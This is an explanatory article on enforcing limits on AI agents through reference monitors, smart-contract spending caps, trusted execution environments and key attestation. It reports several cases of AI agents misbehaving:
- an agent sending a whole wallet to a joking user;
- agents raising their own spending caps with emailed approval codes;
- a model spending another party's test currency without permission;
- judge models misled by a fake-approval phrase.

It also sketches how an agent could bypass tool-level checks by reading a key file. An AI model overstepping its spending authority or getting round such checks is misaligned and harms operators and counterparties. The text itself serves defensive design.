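# How constraints on AI agents are enforced: smart contracts, trusted execution environments, hardware security modules, multi-party computation and off-chain controls

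## What it means to enforce a rule on an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as paying invoices, trading, or calling other software. Its operator is the person or company that deploys it and is responsible for it, and a counterparty is anyone who deals with the agent and could lose by it. Operators usually tell an agent what it may do in written instructions, which the model reads along with the rest of its input. These instructions make some behavior more likely, but nothing compels the model to follow them, and text that a stranger has planted in an invoice or a web page can lead it to do something else. Enforcing a rule means putting a check outside the model that an action must pass before it takes effect, so that a forbidden action fails whatever the model decides.

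Lobstar Wilde, an agent that managed a cryptocurrency project's funds, operated without such a check. Its wallet had no transfer limit and required no second approval. In February 2026, a user jokingly asked it for a small sum to help a sick uncle, and the agent sent everything in the wallet, worth some €200,000 according to Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026). The recipient converted part of it into tens of thousands of euros, and nobody could reverse the transfer.

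A constraint is a rule on the agent's actions precise enough for a machine to check, and an enforcement point is where the check happens. For example, a company that lets an agent manage its funds might cap each payment at $10,000 and each day's total at $50,000, and require a second signature for any payment above $5,000. These figures come from *Constraint Types*, part of the documentation for Bound, a project that applies such limits on the test network of Hedera, a public blockchain.

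### One payment, step by step

Suppose a supplier sends the company an invoice for $7,000. The model reads it and produces a few lines of text that name a payment tool, a recipient and an amount. No money has moved yet. An ordinary program around the model reads those lines and runs the tool, which drafts a transaction to move $7,000 from the company's account to the recipient's. The network won't process the transaction until it has been signed with a key.

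A private key is a very large random number that its holder keeps secret. Software uses it to derive a second number, the public key. The holder can give the public key to anyone because no known method can recover the private key from it in practical time. A digital signature is a short piece of data that software computes from a private key and a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. A hash is a short string computed from data. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. Signing software normally hashes the message and signs the hash. Anyone who has a program's hash can also use it to check whether a copy of the program is identical to the original.

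Checking a signature requires no trust in the signer's computers. In the scheme described in *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a bank needs only another bank's published public key to verify that the other bank authorized an agent's action. But the signature proves only that someone or something used the key, not who used it or whether anyone intended the payment. A payment network treats all valid signatures alike, so whoever can use the key can spend the money.

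The agent's key signs the $7,000 transaction. Because the amount is above $5,000, the operator's key must sign as well. In Bound's *Architecture*, that second key is stored on a Ledger, a small hardware device that displays the recipient and the amount to a person before it signs. The tool then sends the transaction to the network, whose computers check the signatures, apply any limits in the account's program, and record the payment. Settlement on Hedera takes about three seconds. After that, nobody can reverse the payment unless the account's rules include a period for reversals.

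A check could stop the payment at three places on this path. The program that runs the tool could compare the amount with the limits before it does anything. Whoever or whatever holds the key could withhold the signature. The account's program could also reject the transaction, as it does in Bound's *AI Agent Integration*, where a $500 payment clears on the agent's signature, a $7,000 payment clears with the second signature, and a $45,000 payment fails no matter who signs. Later checks cover more routes, since a check in the tool covers only payments that go through the tool, while a check in the account covers every withdrawal. But later checks also have less information to use. The program around the model has the invoice and the conversation, while the account's program has only an address and an amount, so it can't distinguish a fraudulent $4,000 bill from an honest one.

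### Three conditions for an enforcement point

The question of when to rely on a check is older than AI agents. In 1972, a panel working for the US Air Force had to work out how one computer could serve users with different security clearances, some of whom might be hostile and able to write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt to use data or programs with a list of what that user may do. The report required the mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

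These conditions are needed because a monitor that users can alter protects nothing. If some programs can skip the monitor, they become part of the security machinery and must meet the conditions too. There are also no grounds for certifying a system unless someone can establish that its monitor works in all cases. Anderson's example of failure was Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions made it far too large to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

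The second condition, that the control is always invoked, is the hardest to meet with AI agents. Many guardrails run when the agent calls a tool. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kairos* that an agent that can write and run a script may act without calling any tool, so "always invoked" becomes an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the guardrail. Their monitor sits at the edge of a virtual machine, where both tool calls and the agent's own scripts end as file or network operations. In the payment example, suppose the payment tool enforces the limits and the private key is in a file on the same machine. An agent with a command line can read the key, sign a payment of $60,000 and send it to the network without running the tool.

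A second-signature requirement can also fail if the second key is stored where the agent can use it. For operators who want one program to do everything, Bound offers a configuration that puts the agent's key, the operator's key and the Ledger key in the settings of a single process. An agent connected to that process can call the tool for co-signed payments and obtain both signatures with no person involved. The Ledger key is also the one that can change the limits, so an agent that read the key from the settings could raise them. This puts no money at risk on a test network, but with real funds it would remove the separation of keys that the contract depends on, even though the contract itself would be unchanged.

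*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) addresses the third condition with a monitor for tool calls whose core has mathematical proofs checked by a computer. The proofs cover only that core, so users must still trust the code that translates policies and passes calls along, the compiler, and the descriptions of what each tool does. Each of these is a trust assumption, meaning something that must be true for the enforcement to hold but that the mechanism does not guarantee. Anderson also listed such assumptions, including the identification of users and the physical protection of the machine and its communication lines.

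### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all three conditions cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000) proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* for all mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. The monitor observes only one run, so whether that run breaks the rule cannot depend on other runs that might have happened. It cannot observe future steps, so it must intervene as soon as the run so far is unacceptable, even if later steps would have put things right. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

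Rules that meet these demands are "safety properties", a technical term much narrower than the everyday word. If a run breaks such a rule, there is a definite step at which it does so, and nothing that follows can mend it. Write s[..i] for the first i steps of a run s. A set P of permitted runs is a safety property if

s ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that s[..i]t ∉ P for every continuation t.

A monitor can enforce "at most $50,000 a day" by adding each new payment to the day's total so far and blocking the payment if the result exceeds $50,000. It cannot enforce "reply to every customer eventually", because a customer who has waited a year may still get a reply tomorrow, so there is never a point at which the monitor could step in. In Schneider's example of a shop, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver,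 because the seller may stop acting altogether.

A monitor of this type cannot enforce a deadline such as "Reply within 24 hours". The rule is a safety property, since a violation shows when the time runs out, but the monitor could prevent the violation only by stopping the clock, as Schneider argues for a similar rule about waiting times. It can record the breach or warn someone an hour ahead, which is useful but is detection rather than enforcement.

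The rule "give good advice" fails for a different reason. Bad advice leaves the agent at a definite moment, but no program can reliably tell it from good advice. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) separates rules that a machine can check against the data of an action, such as amount and recipient, from rules that depend on meaning and therefore need a fallible judge, typically another model. Such judges are easy to mislead. When Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval to the text under review, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judge models. An operator who needs enforcement has to use a similar rule that a machine can check, such as requiring a licensed adviser's signature before any investment advice is sent.

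Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop a run or let it continue. A monitor that can hold an action back and release it later can enforce more. Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation appears and then releasing both, but a gate that must decide immediately cannot. Because the first step of an attack often looks like legitimate work, Hempel and colleagues' monitor suspends doubtful actions while the agent carries on with a copy, and decides once the consequences are visible. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions among ordinary tasks, this cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without a monitor. When the same system refused every doubtful action, the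 agent completed only 42.7% of the legitimate tasks. Payments can be held only before settlement.

Enforcing the daily limit also requires memory of earlier payments. Six payments of $9,000 total $54,000, but each is under the single-payment cap and the sixth looks the same as the first, so a monitor that checks each payment separately will approve them all. Fernandez ran 500 individually valid requests through two checkers with identical scoring. The checker without memory approved all 500, while the one that kept a history let 2 proceed without escalation.

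Enforcing a daily spending limit requires a running total that the agent cannot write to, or it could reset the total and keep spending. The total should rise before the money leaves. The monitor of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues counts a call against the quota before the tool runs, and does not restore the quota if the tool reports failure, because the outcome may be unknown. The limit also requires a clock that the agent cannot adjust and a definition of a day. If a $50,000 limit resets at midnight, the agent can send $50,000 at 23:59 and another $50,000 at 00:01.

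None of this helps with actions that the rule's author forgot. Schneider observes that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every way of doing it, including obscure ones. Likewise, a spending limit that counts only transfers doesn't count money that leaves the account through a trade at an absurd price, or through a permission that lets someone else withdraw it later.

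### Independence from the agent and from the operator

Anderson's hostile users attacked by writing programs. An AI agent can do that and can also persuade people, for example by emailing the finance department. *Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* (2026) uses this difference to sort constraints into two kinds. A constraint is agent-independent if the agent cannot weaken it through anything it outputs, however capable it becomes. It is agent-influenceable if its enforcement depends at some point on human judgment or on a process the agent can interact with. The essay's main example of the first kind is a spending limit in a smart contract, while human approval belongs to the second. *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reports that constraints of the second kind failed in researchers' tests, where agents used approval codes sent by email to raise their own cryptocurrency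 spending caps.

Bound turns the distinction into a three-part test. A constraint passes if the agent's outputs cannot influence the mechanism that enforces it, the agent cannot modify, bypass or weaken it through any channel, and it would hold even if the agent were optimizing against it. Only constraints that pass count toward the containment bound, which is the loss still possible if every other constraint fails. The containment bound appears in a containment certificate, a signed, machine-readable record for counterparties.

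The three-part test is stricter than it first appears, because an agent that exploits a bug in a smart contract by sending a transaction has bypassed the constraint through its outputs. Applying the label to a smart contract therefore means claiming that this particular contract is correct. The test is also looser in one way, because it omits the essay's requirement that the chance of failure be provably bounded. A device that breaks down once a month for reasons unrelated to the agent could pass. The essay acknowledges that no layer is perfectly hard, since even a formal proof assumes a correct compiler and a secure blockchain, so its risk formula depends on the chance that all layers fail together.

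The second signature is harder to classify. Bound's *Agent-Independent Containment* classes human approval as agent-influenceable, because the agent can persuade the human. Elsewhere Bound calls the Ledger co-signature agent-independent, because a hardware device cannot be persuaded. Both statements are true, but of different things. The agent cannot influence the requirement for a second signature, so it cannot get a $7,000 payment through with only one. But a person decides whether to give that signature, and may have read the agent's explanation of why the invoice is urgent. A worst-case estimate should therefore ignore the $5,000 threshold and rely on the two caps.

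The caps have a similar weakness. Bound calls them agent-independent because only the Ledger's holder can change them. But the holder is also a person, and the essay classes permissions that a human can be talked into changing as agent-influenceable. On a strict reading, a limit that the operator can raise at will is only as independent of the agent as the operator is. The label is still useful if it describes the current rule and the power to change that rule is stated separately.

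That power also matters to anyone about to rely on the $50,000 limit, because the operator might raise it to $5 million tomorrow without any prompting from an agent. Agent-independence does not rule this out. Much of the research on agents does not address it either, because it takes the operator's point of view. Hempel and colleagues, for example, include the operator and the operator's policy among the things their design trusts. That is reasonable for a company guarding against its own agent, but a counterparty has no such reason to trust the company. A limit can have one kind of independence without the other, depending on where it is placed.

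| Where the $50,000 limit sits | Can the agent weaken it? | Can the operator weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the agent's instructions | Yes | Yes |
| A server setting that staff change on request | Yes, by persuading staff | Yes |
| A contract whose limits the operator's hardware key can change | Only by persuading the key's holder | Yes |
| A contract whose limits only an outside firm can change | Only by persuading the firm | Only by persuading the firm |
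| A correct contract with no function for changing its limits | No | No |

The drawback of the last row is that a company whose business doubles cannot raise the limit. It has to move its funds to a new account under a new contract, and the counterparty would want to know about the move.

### Five mechanisms and four questions

Five kinds of mechanism can enforce the example's limits. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run identically by every computer that maintains the chain. It can hold the company's money and reject transfers over the limit. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a protected virtual machine, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. It can run the limit-checking program and issue a signed statement of which code it loaded. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys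 and signs with them without releasing them, so it can restrict signing to what its policy allows. Multi-party computation (MPC) is cryptography that lets several parties produce a signature together without any of them having the whole key. Off-chain controls are checks that ordinary servers and people make without a blockchain, special hardware or cryptography, such as a bank's payment limit or a manager's approval.

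An operator can combine these mechanisms. Schneider showed that several monitors run in sequence enforce all their rules, so a smart contract could enforce the daily cap while an HSM controls the second signature. However, each mechanism has to be assessed separately for who can change the rule, who can check that it is in force, and what must be true for it to hold. Checking may be open to anyone with an internet connection, to a customer with the right software, or only to an auditor whom the operator lets into the building. The conditions for a rule to hold range from the honesty of a chip manufacturer to the secrecy of one key.

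The fourth question is what happens when the mechanism breaks. If the server that keeps the daily total goes down, the payment tool can refuse all payments until it returns or let them through unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended "fail-safe defaults", under which a system grants access only with explicit permission. The theory of safety properties supports this approach because, as Ray notes, a blocked action can never violate such a property. But blocking a payment can still lose money. An agent that has to post collateral by noon and cannot pay because a server is down may lose more than the limit was meant to protect.

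## Smart contracts: limits written into the account

Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, has two kinds of account. The network carries out any transfer from an ordinary account if the signature is valid and the balance covers it, and the owner can't write other limits into the account. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts the private key of such an account with the keys that web services issue, which usually allow only certain requests. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models used a third party's test currency without permission to put a smart contract on a blockchain. Test currency is worthless, but a network processes real money in the same way.

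The other kind of account is a smart contract. It has an address and a balance but no private key of its own, and money leaves only when its code sends it. Because every computer on the chain runs that code, the operator cannot skip a check by altering one server. The code also sets the conditions for a payment, such as requiring two signatures or rejecting any recipient who is not on a list. If the approvers use multi-party computation instead, the contract receives a single signature that does not show how many people took part.

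### How a payment passes through the contract

Most programmable accounts on Ethereum follow ERC-4337, a standard for applications on the chain. To pay the $7,000 invoice, the agent's software writes a request that names the account, the payment, the maximum fee, and a serial number that stops anyone from submitting the request twice. The agent's key signs a hash of the request. Under Ethereum's specification, the hash also covers the identity of the chain and the address of the EntryPoint, a shared contract that processes requests, so nobody can reuse the signature on another chain. The standard lets each account define the contents of the signature field, so the field can also hold the co-signer's signature.

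A computer called a bundler collects requests, tests them, and sends them to the EntryPoint in a batch. The EntryPoint first runs every account's validation code, which checks the signatures, and then calls each account to carry out its payment. If a payment breaks a limit, the account's code cancels it, but the account still owes the fee for the computation.

The gap between the two passes matters for a daily cap. *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), the original draft of the standard, barred validation code from reading the time, because the result could change between the bundler's test and the payment. The running total can also go out of date. Suppose the account has paid out $45,000 in the last 24 hours and a batch contains two requests for $4,000 each. If the validation code compares each request with the $45,000, both pass, and together they bring the total to $53,000.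 The discussion under Mekaoui's *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026) describes the same problem with revoked permissions. If one request in a batch freezes the agent's permission, a later request that has already passed validation still goes through unless the account checks again. Validation can therefore handle signatures and fixed limits, but the code that moves the money has to check the time and the running total.

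In simplified form, the company's account might look like this:

```
validate(request):
    require: the agent's signature matches the request
    require: the fee is below the fee limit
    if the amount is above 5,000:
        require: the co-signer's signature matches the request

pay(recipient, amount):
    require: the EntryPoint is making this call
    require: the recipient is on the allowlist
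    require: amount <= 10,000
    spent = total of all payments in the last 24 hours
    require: spent + amount <= 50,000
    record the amount and the time
    send the amount to the recipient
```

If any "require" line fails, the network undoes everything the call has done. This makes a running total easier to keep than on a server, where the outcome of a payment may be unknown. The code records the payment before sending it. Otherwise, a recipient that is a program could call the account again before the total was updated.

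The line about the EntryPoint stops strangers from calling the payment function directly. Programmers sometimes forget such checks. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real attacks on smart contracts. One of them, in March 2023, took $8.6 million from the cryptocurrency project SafeMoon through a function that did not check who was calling it.

The fee limit is needed because spending caps don't count fees. The request specifies its own fee, and the bundler chooses the address that receives it. Without a fee limit, an agent working with a dishonest bundler could drain the account's ether, Ethereum's currency, through fees.

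Requiring a second signature for payments above $5,000 does not reduce the daily maximum. The agent can still make ten payments of exactly $5,000 on its own signature and reach the $50,000 cap. The requirement does force a thief to split the money into smaller payments, which gives anyone watching more chances to notice.

### Fixed and rolling windows

A daily limit can be coded in several ways. If the total resets at midnight, $100,000 can leave the account in the few minutes around midnight, even though the contract works exactly as written.

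A rolling window has no reset. For payments a₁, a₂, … made at times t₁, t₂, …, the rule is

for every moment t, the sum of all aᵢ with t − 24 hours < tᵢ ≤ t is at most $50,000.

The pseudocode prevents payments in any 24-hour period from exceeding $50,000, because the contract adds each requested payment to those made in the previous 24 hours and rejects it if the total is over the limit. An exact version has to store every recent payment, which costs fees. A cheaper version stores a total for each hour and adds up the current hour and the 24 before it, which makes it slightly stricter than the rule requires.

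Two other designs are easy to mistake for a rolling window. The first starts a 24-hour period when the agent makes a payment, and starts another with the first payment after that period ends. The agent can open a period with a $1 payment, spend the other $49,999 in its last minute, and spend $50,000 more as soon as it ends. The second design refills an allowance continuously, at about $35 a minute, up to a maximum of $50,000. This prevents the sudden double payment, but an agent that empties the allowance and then spends each refill can still spend almost $100,000 in 24 hours. The last column of the table covers a weekend when nobody is watching.

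| How the contract measures a day | Most that can leave within minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most from Friday 18:00 to Monday 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset at midnight | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| New period opens with a payment | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Continuous refill | about $50,000 | $100,000 | about $181,000 |
| Rolling 24 hours | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

Bound's documentation describes its cap as rolling. A counterparty should still check how the code computes the total, because two caps that are both called "rolling" can differ by this much.

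### The standards and what they leave open

ERC-4337 became final in June 2026, nearly five years after its first draft, according to *ERC-4337 reaches Final* (Alexandra, 2026), written for the wallet-software company Etherspot. The standard contains no spending limit itself, but accounts that use it can include one. *ERC-4337* (Lee, 2026), a retrospective by an engineer who builds such accounts, reports about 1.22 billion requests from 62.9 million account addresses. But someone other than the user paid the fee in roughly 90 to 99% of those requests, and Lee found little sign of people moving their main funds out of ordinary accounts. Lee also lists fine-grained permissions among the features that still lack a market. So the shared machinery has been tested thoroughly in use, but spending limits have been tested much less.

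*ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for a company's account to let an agent act for it without giving the agent the company's key. The agent sends its permission and a proposed action to a contract called a Delegation Manager, which checks the permission and then calls the company's account. The standard defines a single function for this and leaves the format of the permission to each manager. As Mekaoui points out, spending caps and revocation come from the MetaMask wallet's Delegation Framework. The standard does not require them, so a wallet can comply with it and still let the agent spend everything. The proposal is still a draft. Its security section ends with "Needs discussion", and as of August 2026 nobody had posted in its discussion thread since April 2025.

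*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a standard for agent wallets, is the closest match to the company's rules. It went from proposal to final status within months in 2026. It requires each policy to name the agent, the permitted actions, the allowed and blocked contracts, a cap per transaction, and an expiry date. The wallet must also check the agent's risk score under another standard, ERC-8126, and refuse to act if the score is too high, which requires trusting whoever produces the scores.

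The standard doesn't fully support the $10,000 and $50,000 limits. The daily cap is optional, and the standard doesn't specify whether a day is fixed or rolling. It has no field for a co-signature threshold. The standard function for reading a policy returns the transaction cap but not the daily one, so a counterparty has to find that elsewhere on the chain. The caps are also in wei, the smallest unit of ether, but most business payments would use a stablecoin, a token that its issuer keeps at one dollar. A stablecoin transfer normally moves no ether and carries its amount in the data sent with the call, so a wallet that compares only the ether value with the cap would let a stablecoin payment of any size through. Developers can add the missing checks, but a counterparty then has to examine their code and can't rely on the wallet's claim to follow the standard.

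Mekaoui, who is working on a rival proposal, also lists ERC-8226, a draft with both per-transaction and cumulative caps, and ERC-8199, a draft that gives the agent a wallet fully separate from the owner's. The separate wallet may be the simplest limit. If the agent's account contains $50,000 and the agent has no access to any other, it cannot lose more than $50,000, however bad the code is. Any further losses depend on who refills the account and how often.

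### Time locks, pauses and allowlists

A time lock delays the execution of a request. The contract records the request publicly and carries it out when the delay ends, unless someone with the power to cancel it does so first. This helps only if someone is watching the requests. A one-day delay is acceptable for most invoices but not for an agent that has to trade at today's price.

Time locks are more useful for changes to the rules. If the operator must wait seven days to raise the daily cap from $50,000 to $5 million, a counterparty who checks at least once a week will learn of the change before it takes effect and can stop dealing with the agent. A lower cap can take effect immediately, since it does not expose anyone to a larger loss.

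A pause function stops all payments until someone lifts the pause. Bound counts it as agent-independent only if a contract enforces it and the agent cannot reach the pause key. Pausing works better against slow theft than fast theft, because an attacker can empty an account in one transaction, before anyone reacts. With a rolling cap, the first $50,000 may be gone by the time the operator notices, but a pause can save the next $50,000. Whoever holds the key, including a thief, can also block honest payments.

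An allowlist restricts payments to recipients the operator has already approved. Bound's *Publish Your First Certificate* counts it as agent-independent when a contract enforces it. An allowlist would stop an agent from paying a stranger because of a planted invoice, but not from paying an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. A trading agent's allowlist contains contracts instead of suppliers, and each entry needs care because an approved exchange may let the agent sell assets at a terrible price. A blocklist is far weaker because anyone can create a new address for free.

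### What else has to be true

A contract inherits the weaknesses of the chain that runs it. If enough of the computers that maintain the chain collude, they can block transactions or agree on a false record. On Ethereum, the colluders would need billions of dollars at stake, but on a small chain a handful of companies may be enough.

A contract can also fail because of a fault in its compiler, the program that translates the readable code programmers write into the instructions that the network runs. In July 2023, attackers took about $70 million from pools on Curve, an exchange, because some versions of the Vyper compiler had translated a correctly written lock into a faulty one. The attackers later returned much of the money.

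A larger risk for most operators is the key that can change the contract. Code on a blockchain is permanent, so developers who want to fix mistakes later often use a proxy, a small contract that holds the money and forwards each call to a second contract containing the rules. Whoever holds the proxy's key can point it to a contract with different rules, so the spending cap can fail if the key is stolen or its holder makes a bad decision.

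The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how approval can fail even when several people have to sign. On February 21, 2025, attackers took about 400,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from a wallet that required multiple signatures. Investigators hired by Bybit found that the attackers had got into a developer's computer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page that Bybit's staff used for signing. The page showed a routine transfer, but the signers' hardware devices received a request to replace the program behind the wallet and did not display it in a form that people could easily understand. The signers approved it, the wallet's contract correctly verified their signatures, and the new program let the attackers take everything.

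A spending cap in the old program would not have helped Bybit, because replacing a program is not a payment. An account with a $50,000 limit needs separate, stricter rules for changes to the account itself. A time lock on upgrades would have given Bybit's staff a chance to notice the replacement before it took effect, but someone would still have had to compare it with what they thought they had signed. For the $7,000 invoice, the co-signer's device has to show the real recipient and amount, and the co-signer has to read them.

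A dollar limit can also depend on market prices. A contract can count stablecoins as dollars, but if the agent trades other assets too, the contract needs a price feed, a service that reports market prices to it. An attacker who makes the feed report a tenth of the true price can get $100,000 of assets past a $10,000 cap. Price manipulation was the root cause of 23% of the attacks that Huang and colleagues collected. A cap in ether needs no feed, but its dollar value changes with the price of ether. A four-ether cap is worth $10,000 when ether trades at $2,500, and $20,000 if the price doubles.

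The limits also work only if all money leaves through the code that counts it. If the agent can grant another address an allowance to withdraw tokens later, those withdrawals bypass the payment function and aren't added to the daily total. A recent change to Ethereum, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary account take on the behavior of a smart contract without changing its address, so a company can add limits to an account that already holds its funds. However, anyone with the account's original private key still has full control and can ignore those limits. A counterparty who sees the contract's code at the address therefore has to find out whether such a key exists.

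Within these assumptions, a smart contract gives outsiders better evidence than most other mechanisms. Anyone with some skill can read the limits, the balance and the identity of the upgrade key from the chain, without asking the operator. Developers had published source code that matched the program on the chain for 79% of the attacked contracts in CyberChainBench. For the rest, a reader would have had to work from the compiled instructions.

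### What a proof covers, and the Balancer loss

In an audit, people review the code for mistakes. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that the code satisfies a stated property for every possible input and every order of calls. For the daily cap, the proof would show that the rolling-window rule above holds when the account opens and that no function in the contract can break it. Testing cannot establish this because it tries only some of the cases.

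A proof shows that the contract satisfies a property, but the operator has to choose the right property. A contract proven never to pay more than $50,000 per calendar day could still let the agent send $100,000 around midnight. A proof of the rolling rule might cover transfers but not allowances. The proof may also assume that the stablecoin's own contract behaves as expected. Some tools analyze the compiled program instead of the source code, so the operator doesn't have to trust the compiler.

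In contract arithmetic, a property that seems natural to prove can be too weak to prevent a theft. On November 3, 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts on several blockchains. Several firms had audited the code, and it had been running for years. The contracts work with whole numbers, so they have to round after a division, and the attacker exploited one place where the code rounded in the trader's favor. In an ordinary trade, the error was worth a tiny fraction of a cent. The attacker created conditions in which it was large relative to the amounts involved, then repeated it many times within a transaction. The theft would still have been possible if someone had correctly proved that each ordinary trade was accurate to within one unit.

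Balancer had a pause function, but it could no longer be used on many of the affected pools because its time limit had passed. The designers had set that limit so that users would not have to trust the holder of the pause key forever.

The company's spending limit is much simpler than an exchange. It adds and compares whole numbers but never divides, so nothing needs rounding. That makes it a good candidate for a complete proof, as long as the operator doesn't add features. A price conversion, for example, would require division, rounding and a price feed.

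### How well AI models find flaws

An audit reflects what its reviewers could find at the time. It is weaker evidence of safety when later reviewers or attackers are more capable, and AI models have been getting better quickly.

Early in 2026, AI agents were better at exploiting flaws in smart contracts than at finding them. EVMbench, a test by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses 120 flaws from 40 professional audits. The best model exploited 72% of the flaws in one part of the test, while the best score for finding flaws was 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Hints about where to look raised the success rate for exploits from 63% to 96%. These scores are approximate, because OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts, reviewed the test and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody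 could exploit in practice.

Tests on past attacks have a different problem, because the model may be able to look up the answer. MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System* describes an experiment at the investment firm a16z in which a model produced profitable attacks in 10 of 20 price-manipulation cases. The model had looked up the real attackers' transactions. Without that access, it succeeded in 2 cases, although it still identified the underlying flaws. Written procedures raised the success rate to 70%, but the researchers had drawn them from the same 20 cases.

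Huang and colleagues restricted network access and ran models against copies of the blockchains from before each attack. Their best overall configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex tool, scored 37.5% for finding flaws and 43.7% for exploiting them when given the type of flaw and the function involved. Searching a contract cost $1.30 on average, and attempting an exploit cost $2.39. The median theft in the collection was $49,000, enough to pay for both steps on about 13,000 contracts, so an attacker can profit even if very few attempts succeed.

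Stronger models have done better. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 12 contracts whose flaws had become public only after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. It exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, stealing $35 million in simulation. The researchers estimated that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's recent models was doubling every 0.7 months, though the estimate rests on few contracts and a few large ones dominate the total. Newer models have since outperformed Mythos Preview on related work. In May 2026, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 cases on ExploitBench, a test of flaws in browser software. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on the same test.

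Every contract in these tests was known to have a flaw, so the figures don't measure how likely a particular audited contract is to fail. A short spending-limit contract with a complete proof may have no flaws. But the results make a clean audit weaker evidence that a contract is free of flaws, especially if the code is complex and was last audited before the current models came out. A certificate that cites an audit should therefore give the audit's date. The operator can use the same models to search for flaws before an attacker does, and can repeat the search whenever a better model comes out.

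Finding a flaw also helps only if someone can act on it. Only 153 of the 541 cases in CyberChainBench involved a proxy that would have let developers replace the code, and GPT-5.5 repaired 23.4% of the cases in which the researchers could test a repair. Without a proxy, the operator has to move the money to a new contract before someone else finds the flaw. If that fails, the daily cap may offer no protection, since an account with a $50,000 cap and $2 million in it can lose the full $2 million if the flaw bypasses the cap. This is a good reason to keep most of the company's money elsewhere.

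## Trusted execution environments: proving which code is running

If the company keeps its money in an ordinary account, the limit has to apply before anyone uses the key. A program on a server could hold the key and refuse to sign payments over the limit. But whoever runs the server could edit the program, or copy the key from memory and sign payments themselves. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent both, and to let outsiders check which program has the key.

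### Isolation and measurement

A cloud computer usually runs virtual machines for many customers under a hypervisor, a program that divides the processor and memory among them. The hypervisor, and anyone who controls it, can normally read all of that memory. A TEE removes this access. Intel (2024) describes its version for virtual machines, in which the processor stops the hypervisor from reading or changing a protected machine's memory and encrypts that memory with a key it uses for no other machine.

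Isolation alone doesn't help a counterparty, because the operator may have loaded a program with no limits. The TEE therefore hashes the program as it loads. This hash, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a single digit of the program's spending cap.

The measurement covers only what the TEE loads at the start. If the program reads its limit from a settings file afterwards, the measurement is the same whether the file sets the limit at $50,000 or $5 million. Developers can avoid this by building the settings into the image the TEE loads. Magic, a wallet company, does this with the public keys its program uses to check logins.

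### Attestation step by step

An attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that reports the measurement. Suppose a counterparty wants to confirm that the company's payments go through a signing program with a $50,000 daily cap. IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* sets out the sequence for Intel's hardware, and other TEEs use similar ones:

1. The counterparty sends the signing program a new random number.
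2. The program passes the number to the TEE, along with any other data that it wants the hardware to sign.
3. The TEE signs the measurement and the data with a key that neither the program nor the machine's owner can read.
4. The counterparty checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, looks for its own random number, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The signed content is a pair (m, d), where

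m = Hash(program) and d = Hash(random number, public key of the payment account).

The random number stops the operator from presenting an old attestation from when a different program was running. Without the public key, the company could run a correct signing program for show and keep its money under another key.

To find the expected measurement, the counterparty can build the program from its published source code and hash the result. This works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file. If the source is secret, the counterparty has to accept a hash from the operator or an auditor and trust their description of the code. The attestation also identifies the version of the TEE's own firmware. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, after Intel fixes a flaw in this firmware, people who rely on a machine can use attestation to check that it has the fix.

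### Releasing a key only to the right code

A signing program has to get its key back after a restart, but many TEEs have no storage of their own. The key therefore has to be stored elsewhere in encrypted form, and a mechanism has to control which program can decrypt it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes how the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase does this with its key management service. Coinbase's signing program creates each wallet's private key inside the TEE and encrypts it with a second key, which the service then encrypts with a master key. After a restart, the program sends the service an attestation and a request to decrypt the second key. The service does so only if the measurement in the attestation matches the one in its access policy. If someone deletes the spending rule from the program, the measurement changes and the service rejects the request.

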